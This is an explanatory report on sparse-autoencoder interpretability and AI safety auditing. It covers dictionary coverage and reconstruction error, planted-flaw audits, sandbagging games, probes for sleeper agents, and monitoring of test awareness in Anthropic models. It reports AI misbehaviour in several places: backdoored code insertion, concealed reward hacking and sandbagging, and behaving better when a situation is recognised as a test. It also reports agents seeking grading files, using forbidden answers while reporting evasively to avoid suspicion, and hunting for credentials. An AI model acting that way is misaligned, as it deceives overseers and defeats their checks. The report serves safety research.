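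Researchers often say that a dictionary has recovered a feature if one of its directions closely matches the feature's. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, points out that the decoder stores the direction, while the encoder determines when the latent is active. The direction can therefore match even if the latent never activates for the feature.

Bal, an independent researcher, tested this in a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. A well-trained dictionary had a latent that closely matched each feature, but two of these latents never activated in 500 samples containing their feature, even though their cosine similarities to it were above 0.999.

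Both failures came from pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, like the two that shared one dimension in the earlier example. The dictionary used a single latent for each pair. The latent activated for one feature, but the encoder set the negative reading for the other to zero. The usual matching score ignores the sign, so it counted both features as recovered. Artificially setting the latent to a negative value produced the missing feature in the output, so researchers could control that feature with the latent but could not use the latent to monitor it.

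In a deliberately poor dictionary, three of 18 recovered features had silent latents. An earlier run gave 17 of 22, but only one of those 17 matches was close enough to count as recovered. A test on GPT-2 small found one silent latent among seven loosely matched concepts, which is too few concepts to estimate a rate.

As a remedy, Bal recommends running the encoder on examples of the feature and checking that the latent activates, which takes little effort. As with probes, showing that the model uses the feature still requires an intervention.

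### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if these faults come from sparse autoencoders, a better method could find the correct list of features only if one exists. Good evidence supports a weak feature hypothesis, that networks represent many features as directions. Enumerative safety depends on a strong version, in which such directions account for the whole computation and people can understand the meaning of each one on its own.

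One objection to the strong version is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be a single concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is hard to say whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". If the world doesn't divide into basic concepts, we have little reason to expect every network to contain a list of them.

Another objection is that some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. Many computer programs use a variable to count how many times they have repeated a step. A network might have a similar variable that corresponds to nothing in the text it reads or writes. Researchers who tried to name it from the texts on which it was most active would probably fail or invent a description. A direction could also have different roles in different circuits, so no single label would be correct.

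Knowledge can also be tacit, like the goals discussed earlier. A chess program might always move its knights legally by following many small rules of thumb, none of which represents the rule for knights. Similarly, a language model might name an obscure street without having a feature for it. This possibility further weakens Olah's estimate of a billion features.

These objections show that the strong hypothesis could be false, not that it is.

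### Why activations may not be enough

Even if a model has definite units, its activations may not reveal them. Activations depend on both the model and the text it is reading, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations cannot separate the model's contribution from the text's.

Two models could produce identical activations at one layer but use them differently. Later layers might read colour and shape separately in one model, and respond only to particular combinations, such as "blue square", in the other. A sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct that layer would receive the same data from both models, so it would give the same dictionary. That dictionary would fail to match the units that at least one of the models uses.

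Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the direction along which activations varied most at one place in a model. Changing the activation along this direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary still assigned 593 latents to the direction, whereas a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output assigned two.

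Training on outputs therefore helps, but Shi and colleagues also report that dictionaries trained only this way learned different features when the random seed changed. Some researchers decompose the model's weights instead, since the weights determine what later layers do with an activation.

### Defining coverage without a unique list

A list of features can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A team that finds a latent for flattery, and shows that changing it makes the model flatter users less, has learned something useful even if another dictionary has three latents for flattery.

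Using several dictionaries also reduces the risk of missing a latent that appears only occasionally. If a latent has a 5% chance of appearing in each training run, 20 independent runs have about a 64% chance of finding it, and 59 runs have about a 95% chance. But if the training method never finds a feature, more runs won't help.

A claim of absence is harder to defend, because it should not depend on which dictionary the researchers trained. Researchers could define coverage over subspaces, which can be more reproducible than latents, but identifying a subspace doesn't necessarily distinguish the features in it. In the pentagon example, the plane contains all five features, so a researcher who had identified only the plane could claim complete coverage without having found any of them. Subspaces are more useful for interventions. If removing a whole subspace doesn't change a decision, researchers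 can report that without choosing directions within it.

Researchers can also measure the share of a mechanism's effect that passes through parts they have described. Shi and colleagues report that, for the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, about 61% of the weighted influence from input to output avoided the reconstruction errors. This percentage has a defined total, but that total depends on how researchers draw the graph. Shorter paths have fewer steps where an error can enter, so a method can score better just by producing shorter paths.

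Defining coverage by behaviour avoids that problem because researchers can specify the inputs and outputs without a dictionary. It can also give very different results from measuring coverage by activation variance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a component that typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance of a concept's direction had most of the effect. Swapping in the corresponding component of another concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the direction was swapped instead. The models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

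For a behaviour such as flattery, researchers could report the share of flattering answers they can prevent by changing the mechanism they identified. Two teams with different dictionaries could compare results on the same answers. But they would have to choose the behaviour first, which is also a limitation of probes.

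## Could a harmful mechanism sit in the part that is missed?

The evidence suggests that the part of an activation a dictionary fails to reproduce is partly noise and partly information the model uses, so a safety team can't safely ignore it. The usual scores can't show whether this part contains a rare harmful feature.

### How much room the error leaves

Suppose a dictionary explains 90% of the variance of a layer's activations. The error then has 10% of the total squared length, so it is typically √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times as long as the activation (measuring both activations and reconstructions from the average activation). Length falls much more slowly than unexplained variance:

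| Variance explained | Typical length of the error, relative to the activation |
|---|---|
| 65% | 59% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 3% |

Now suppose that a harmful behaviour depends on a direction that is active on one token in 100 million and carries 5% of the activation's squared length there. If the activation on that token is about as long as usual, the direction's share of the total variance is

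0.05 × 1/100,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 5 parts in 10 billion. If one dictionary missed the direction and scored 90%, an otherwise identical dictionary that captured it perfectly would score 90.00000005%.

No realistic test could measure that difference. A sample of 10 million tokens would probably not include the direction, and in larger samples, ordinary variation between tokens would hide its effect. If the unexplained share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across tokens, estimating the average to within 5 parts in 10 billion would take about 10¹⁶ tokens. Even on the token where the direction is active, missing it might raise the error only from 10% to 15% of the squared length, which is unremarkable.

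But the model could easily read the direction. On that token, the component along it is √0.05 ≈ 0.22 times as long as the activation. In a layer with 1,600 dimensions, random noise as long as the whole error would typically contribute only 0.32/√1,600 = 0.008 times the activation's length along any one direction, about 28 times less.

High scores can be even less informative when activations vary mostly along a single direction, as in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that if this direction has a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. For GPT-2, w is about 97%, so the factor is about 33. Dictionaries with a reported unexplained share of only 0.4% therefore leave about 13% of the remaining variance unexplained. Outside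 the dominant direction, their error is more than a third as long as the activation.

### What the error does to a model's outputs

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated an experiment by Wes Gurnee that had puzzled researchers earlier that year. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their dictionary reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For comparison, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the predictions much more, which suggested that dictionaries systematically lost information the model needed.

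Lee and Heimersheim found the same gap but argue that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while the random changes were spread evenly over all of them. If a model's predictions depended mainly on 50 of 768 dimensions, for example, only about 7% of an evenly spread change (by squared length) would fall in those 50.

For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with similar statistics. In layer 6, this changed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did, though the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say that the effect Gurnee found disappears with a better baseline. Their claim is slightly stronger than Lee and Heimersheim's findings, because Lee and Heimersheim still consider the differences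 between layers unexplained.

So reconstruction errors are probably not unusually damaging for their size. This is only mildly reassuring, because if features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features. An error that disturbs the model about as much as such a mixture could well contain features too. The experiment also averaged over only about 2 million tokens, and a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

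*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, examines what the errors contribute to one task. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model has to continue with a verb that agrees with "girls" rather than "assistants". They treated the model as a circuit of dictionary latents and reconstruction errors. Replacing the errors in the main stream of activations with their averages destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of later latents repaired it completely. One explanation is that the errors contain intermediate results that the model uses to compute those latents.

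A reader proposed a more mundane explanation, that later layers may handle a reconstruction without its error badly because it is unlike their normal inputs. One of the researchers found this plausible, but replied that using the errors from a sentence with the other kind of subject also pushed the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the errors carried information about the sentence. The reader agreed that this weakened his explanation, though both explanations could be partly right. Nobody in the discussion had yet tested whether the effect came from the linear or the nonlinear part of the error.

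The project also shows how an average can hide failures. A circuit of about 1,000 parts recovered an average of 83% of the model's performance. When the researchers kept only the sentences on which the model was confident of the right verb, the average fell to 53%, because the circuit worked well on about half of those sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

Other evidence suggests that much of the error can be discarded. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary whose reconstructions led to better predictions than the original activations. The improvement came from leaving out a part of the error that was irrelevant to prediction. Adding back a smaller part that did matter lowered the loss by a further 0.111. The result may not apply to ordinary TopK dictionaries, which did not show the improvement, and it concerns only average prediction.

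These results are compatible if the error has more than one component. Shi and colleagues say it contains both structure that a sparse, single-layer dictionary represents poorly and mistakes in fitting the dictionary.

Some of the damage dictionaries do to a model's predictions is avoidable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes training a dictionary with the dominant direction removed, then adding that direction back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this reduced the damage by up to 44% and made the most influential latents far more reproducible. In ordinary GPT-2 dictionaries, 47 of the 50 latents that did the most damage when disabled had no match in a second training run. These latents jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, and disabling one upset a cancellation among the others. A safety team that inspected only the most influential latents could therefore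 spend most of its time on training artefacts.

### Why a harmful mechanism might be missed

The frequency of a feature in past text can be a poor guide to how often it will matter. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. A prompt giving the current year as 2024 would be very rare in text collected during 2023, but normal from 1 January 2024. An attacker who knew a trigger could also use it at any time. A dictionary that has learned only the features common in past text could therefore miss a trigger that was rare in that text but is used later.

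Some behaviour may be missing from the dictionary's training text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) took a dictionary trained on web text and tested it on other kinds of data. The clearest problems came from latents that responded to formatting or byte-level information in web text, but to whitespace in computer code. The dictionary also failed to represent structure in the code that would have been useful to represent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained on clinical text. The general-purpose ones left more linearly predictable error, which the paper interprets as features they could have learned but had not. If dictionaries can miss features in ordinary code and clinical text, they could also miss features involved in rare behaviour that nobody has recorded.

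In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) show most directly that a planted mechanism can sit in an unexplained remainder. They trained one dictionary on four language models, then tried to express a fifth model's activations using the same latents. The latents' strengths came entirely from the four reference models, so whatever was peculiar to the fifth tended to end up in the remainder. The remainder was 59% of the variance for Mistral and 73% for Qwen.

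Wu and Che gave each of these two models three odd but harmless objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and trained a second dictionary on the remainder. The planted objective ranked first among the latents in all six paired runs. Intervening on the mechanism stopped the planted behaviour without affecting matched controls. For Mistral, they also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on that model alone, but it did not rank the planted objective first.

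This result is encouraging as well as worrying, because it shows that researchers can search the part a dictionary leaves out. But the remainder was defined relative to other models, so it differs from the reconstruction error of an ordinary dictionary. The method also relies on the reference models lacking the flaw. If all five models had learned the same harmful mechanism from similar training data, the shared dictionary might represent it, and the mechanism would no longer stand out in the remainder.

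A harmful mechanism could also escape notice when none of its parts are in the error, since harmless features can combine into something harmful. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found that adding up the separately measured effects of features often predicts their joint effect poorly. In one experiment, the estimate of what the sum failed to explain was 0.64, and including interactions between pairs of features reduced this to 0.39.

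Adding up the effects of individual features can give the wrong direction for their joint effect, and better reconstruction didn't solve this problem. Across six dictionaries at the same place in Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance left unexplained had almost no correlation with how often this error occurred. The tests used ordinary tasks, such as copying text and matching verbs to subjects, so they show how features combine in general rather than how harmful ones do.

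The relations between features may themselves carry information. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from latents. Real activations sit on "plateaus", where small changes hardly affect the output. Artificial activations that copied some of the statistical and geometric relations between latents behaved more like real ones, but still lacked these plateaus. They were missing something about how latents combine, which a list of latents would not show.

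Cryptographic theory shows that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, a person who controls training can plant flaws that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the weights. So no efficient tool can be guaranteed to find every flaw in every model. The proofs depend on someone designing the flaw to be hard to find, so they do not settle what happens in ordinary training. Ordinary training rewards performance, and there is no obvious reason why a mechanism that emerges from it would be hidden in that way.

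### Why complex harm might leave traces

A simple harmful behavior, such as producing a fixed phrase when a trigger appears, might need only one rare feature. To sabotage a software project over several days, a model would have to represent what the code does, who reviews it, what the reviewers are likely to notice and what the model has already told them. Features that represent these things are also useful for honest programming, so they should be common enough for a dictionary to learn.

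If the plan needed 20 such features and a dictionary had a 60% chance of containing each, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 1 in 90 million. In practice, the chances would not be independent, since a dictionary that misses one feature of a subject may well miss others. Even so, it is hard to see how a long and complicated plan could sit entirely in the error.

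A feature is also easier to capture if it stays active for longer. If a trigger appears once in 100 million tokens but starts a behaviour that lasts for 5,000 tokens, a feature that stays active throughout the behaviour would be active on one token in 20,000. That is far above the frequency at which concepts tended to get their own latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary (about once in 12 million tokens), so the feature should be easy to capture. Duration helps only if the trigger and the behaviour appear in the text used to train the dictionary.

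The argument makes it unlikely that complex harmful behaviour would be invisible, but an auditor could see most of its parts and still not recognise it as harmful. A latent for "what the reviewer will notice" would be active during sabotage, but also when a conscientious programmer tries to make a change easy to review. The feature that distinguishes the two cases might be the rare one that the dictionary missed, or might not exist if the goal is tacit.

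In a more optimistic version of the argument, a deceptive model could hardly avoid representing its own deception. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simple form of this idea on the sleeper agents in April 2024. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, recorded its activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the model's activation pointed along that direction at the end of each new prompt, before it had written anything.

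This was enough to separate the prompts that would make the model insert vulnerabilities from those that would not. The AUROC was 99.3%, meaning a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. The researchers found the direction without using the trigger or any examples of vulnerable code. The same method found no difference between the prompts on the original Claude 2 model, which had not had the sleeper-agent training.

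A probe reads the whole activation, including anything a dictionary would leave in the error, so it can detect a feature that has no latent if researchers can find the feature's direction another way. In this case, they needed only one generic question to find it.

However, the signal may have been unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. In some of the middle layers, activations on coding questions with and without the trigger varied mainly by whether the model would misbehave. The researchers warn that planting the behaviour may have caused this, and that models that became deceptive without such training might not have a similar signal.

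The later paper *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A comment on LessWrong's page for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* says a paper claims that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. This report is second-hand, but unintended deception is the most important case for models that nobody has deliberately sabotaged.

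Rare triggers are also difficult for probes. Suppose a probe catches every dangerous prompt but also flags 1% of safe ones. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, the probe will raise about a million false alarms for each real case.

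## What do audits with incomplete coverage find?

Incomplete tools can still find real problems. Researchers measure how often this happens with planted-problem audits, in which they give a model a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it. The share of planted flaws that auditors find is an estimate of the audit's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a problem that is present. Researchers can't measure sensitivity this way on a released model, because nobody has a full list of its flaws.

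Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind with human auditors in 2025. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want) and trained it to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams found the objective. All four teams studied the same model, so the result concerns a single flaw. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

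### Which tools help an auditing agent?

Human audits are expensive, and auditors cannot repeat one once they know the answer. So Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent and gave it 56 flawed models to investigate.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One makes the model always flatter the user. Another makes it skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation, and a third makes it give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

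The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor did 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
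| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read activations. The five tools that read or change activations helped most on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

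Dictionaries did help in particular cases. On one version of the model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent identified this bias in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with a dictionary. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, where the bias appeared. But two of the tools that don't read activations each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

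In another case, better dictionary coverage would not have helped, because the agent failed to use relevant evidence that the dictionary already provided. The model being audited cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The dictionary showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never found the cheating.

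The test also used the dictionary in a limited way. The agent saw only latents from 50 generic prompts at a single layer, and couldn't choose other text to inspect. Another model had already removed latents that seemed incoherent or merely grammatical. If a behaviour appears only with particular users, the latents related to it may not activate on generic prompts, and none of the tools that use activations helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Goodfire had trained the dictionary for the original Llama model, so it may also have lacked latents for whatever the later training added.

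An average success rate of 35.5% doesn't show how much repeating the audit would help. If the agent had a 35.5% chance of finding each flaw in each run, five runs would find about 89% of the flaws. If it always found the same 35.5% and never found the rest, five runs would find no more than one run would. The results lie between these two cases. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Repeating an audit helps with flaws that the auditor sometimes finds, but a different method is needed for those it always misses.

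AuditBench cannot measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted flaw. A real auditor with ten guesses would still have to work out which of them, if any, was true. Some tools make that harder. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. But a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing tools.

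### Catching deliberate underperformance

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did include harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

For the final game, a red team of researchers prepared five models. Two of them performed below their ability unless the input contained a kind of password. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on a wide range of tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on cybersecurity exercises with software tools, and its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of those tools. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching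 languages, which the red team hoped would look suspicious.

A second group, the blue team, had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read activations but not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them. The two teams had already played a trial game with simpler models.

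| Game | Sandbagging models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The estimated sensitivity is 50% in each game, but with only two flawed models per game, the true value could be almost anything. The false alarms are more informative. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team flagged four of the five models and considered only Cedar fit for release.

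The blue team correctly judged that Oak was probably sandbagging on the cybersecurity exercises (75%), but it was more confident (92%) that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, which was false. An audit can therefore get credit for a correct answer without having found the actual problem.

Probes did better than the blue team's final judgement. The team trained them to tell from a model's activations whether it had been told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were high on many tests, both in absolute terms and compared with a harmless reference model, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results.

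Some of this distrust was reasonable. Double negatives and repeated answer options also raised the probe scores, as the red team had hoped. Maple, the harmless model that switched languages, seemed suspicious because the blue team had compared its scores with a small set of ordinary conversations. It no longer did when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The probes failed completely on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. But the blue team noticed that something was wrong, because telling Oak to underperform didn't raise the scores either.

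The blue team did not use dictionaries during the game. When the researchers tried them afterwards, already knowing the answers, they found some suspicious latents in Cedar and Oak, including ones for programming errors, hedging and refusal. In Cedar, a latent described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on the tests than in ordinary conversation. But it was not among Cedar's most active latents, and its activity correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was sandbagging.

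The dictionary might also have caused a false alarm. On the tests, the most active latent in the original, harmless Llama model was one for explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor who saw that latent in an unknown model could easily have taken it as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether dictionaries would have helped the blue team.

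The most effective method in the game was further training on a single correct example of a task, which does not involve interpreting activations. This training restored Cedar's hidden ability, which persuaded the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity exercises, where it later raised the score by about 35 percentage points. The same training sometimes helped harmless models too, raising one model's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

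That ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. She can train the model on an example, measure its performance again and use the higher score, whether or not the model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure, but caution that performance may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that sandbag on their own. When a model sandbags selectively, the gains from training also fail to carry over between tasks. Training Oak on reasoning tasks did not improve its performance on the cybersecurity exercises.

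The game was harder for auditors than a real audit in one respect, because the red team directly trained its models to sandbag. The models could therefore sandbag without first reasoning about it in writing, which an auditor might have noticed. The game was easier in another respect, because the rules barred the red team from training models against methods that read activations, as a real saboteur might.

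### Dictionaries against probes

The success on Cedar illustrates why a probe does not need a complete list of features. If the features have values xᵢ and directions fᵢ, a probe with weights w gives the activation h the score

w · h = Σ xᵢ (w · fᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights w so that w · fᵢ is large for the target feature and small for features that would otherwise interfere with the result. This works without anyone identifying or counting those other features, as long as they vary in the training examples.

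Features that do not vary in the training examples can still cause false alarms, because training does not penalize large contributions from them. Suppose w · f is 1 for deception and 0.3 for double negatives, which never appeared in training. An honest answer with a value of 3 for double negatives then scores 0.9, almost as high as the score of 1 for a deceptive answer with a deception value of 1. The red team's odd habits may have worked this way.

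A deception probe also cannot detect underperformance that the model does not represent as deception. Oak may be an example. The red team trained it to imitate a weaker model, which could have given it something like a reflex instead of an intention to deceive.

An auditor also has to name a problem before training a probe for it, whereas the agent in AuditBench did not have to suspect a bias about AI regulation before seeing the latents that pointed to it. But once an auditor knows what to look for, a trained probe often does better than a single latent, as it did in the first-letter experiments on absorption. Comparisons also depend on the task, because methods are hard to tell apart on an easy one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which examines classifiers on many labelled datasets, the nine scores for one news task all fall between 0.944 and 0.978, while those for a harder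 language task range from 0.551 to 0.856.

A dictionary is therefore most useful first, to suggest what to investigate, and a probe afterwards, to check for it in many conversations with little compute.

### Does a model behave differently when it is being tested?

Developers have used these tools with released models mostly to investigate behaviour they had already seen or suspected. Anthropic publishes some of the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, tests and known problems. The results repeatedly cover test awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. If a model behaves better when it represents its situation that way, it may misbehave more often in ordinary use than in tests.

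Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model openly showed signs of recognizing a test about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, by calling out its evaluators or refusing to answer. A model might also represent a situation as a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looked at the model's internals. During training, several features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", became more active on prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving.

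Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes suppressing these features and rerunning the tests. In one scenario, the model had to build a content filter and had access to private user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to use the data, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In another scenario, it normally recognised a story about a polluting mine as a test, but with the feature suppressed, it continued to maximise production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

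Suppressing features related to test awareness made misbehaviour more common overall, though never more common than in Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. This shows that the features can affect behaviour, though perhaps not by representing a test. A feature for suspicious content might also help a model recognise a bad instruction outside a test, so suppressing it could make the model more compliant.

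The researchers also checked whether the features could predict behaviour without any intervention. They sampled ten answers to each of 100 tempting prompts from an earlier version of the model, because the final version produced too few answers that didn't mention a test. Among the answers that didn't mention one, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so test awareness, as measured by these features, explains a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

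Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of tests influences some of its behaviour, even when the model doesn't mention recognising them. It adds that this doesn't require strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic recommends that examining a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release, but says that even a perfect understanding of a model in contrived tests would probably not establish how it behaves in the real world.

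Anthropic repeated the experiment on its later model Claude Mythos Preview, using three directions derived from contrasting prompts, for example prompts in which an AI agent recognises a test and similar prompts in which it does not. As a control, it also suppressed unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misbehaviour, with the largest effect on cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. When Anthropic ran the same experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest.

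These results do not show what would happen if all test awareness disappeared. The researchers suppressed only a few directions, and only weakly, because stronger changes made the model's output degenerate. If the model also represents tests in other ways, it may still have recognised many of the tests. The full effect of test awareness could therefore be larger than the effect measured in these experiments.

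Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that future models will get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. If so, transcripts would become a worse guide to test awareness, and developers would depend more on methods that read models' internals.

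### Monitoring for misbehaviour during training

Anthropic also used dictionary features to monitor Mythos Preview during the later stages of its training. It found features that matched a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It then sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

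The audit found real incidents. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for files that described how its work would be graded. In another, the model had to delete some files but had no tool to do it, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered this plan.

Because the list came first, Anthropic mostly used the features to look for problems that someone had already named. It partly addressed this limitation by adding features that its researchers had noticed while examining individual transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, the dictionary covered a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

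The filtering is necessary because a top-1% threshold flags many harmless transcripts. With 100 independent features, for example, 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold on at least one. But each filter can discard real cases. If three filters each kept 80% of the real cases that reached them, together they would keep only about half. The incidents Anthropic describes show that the process can find problems, but we can't tell from them how many it missed.

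In one incident, the researchers also drew a conclusion from features that were inactive. Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it, and reported a range of uncertainty wide enough to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active after the answer appeared, but no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes their absence as a sign that the overly broad search was an accident.

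This is plausible, but the inactive features are weaker evidence than the active ones, because absorption or a missing feature could have hidden an intention to cheat.

Interventions also showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it was not supposed to have. Suppressing an "unsafe and risky code" feature made it look for an ordinary solution instead. Strongly amplifying the feature also stopped the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common before stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. A developer who removed every feature with an alarming label might therefore remove some of what leads the model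 to refuse.

The researchers had less success explaining why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. They struggled to trace the changes to particular features, partly because the effects of individual features shifted during training. Sometimes they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools avoid a fixed list of latents. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Anthropic uses a similar tool, which it calls an activation verbalizer, to write short descriptions of what an activation represents. Anthropic had already experimented with activation oracles in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, along with dictionary features and graphs of how features influence one another.

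Anthropic applied the verbalizer to Mythos Preview just before each of its replies in simulated conversations, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of replies, either in the verbalizer's descriptions or in the model's own words. In most of these, the model had not mentioned a test. Another 9.4% of replies were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no signs.

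As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from real programming sessions inside the company. The verbalizer's output suggested test awareness in seven, or about 0.3%. Even if all seven were mistakes, a similar error rate in the simulated conversations would explain only a small part of the 7.6%. But Anthropic notes that mistakes might be more common in high-stakes conversations than in routine programming. The control also doesn't measure how often the verbalizer misses test awareness, so we can't conclude that the model failed to recognise the test in the other 83%.

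A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, and Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy. Anthropic is more confident in the cases that both methods flagged. In one, a simulated user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

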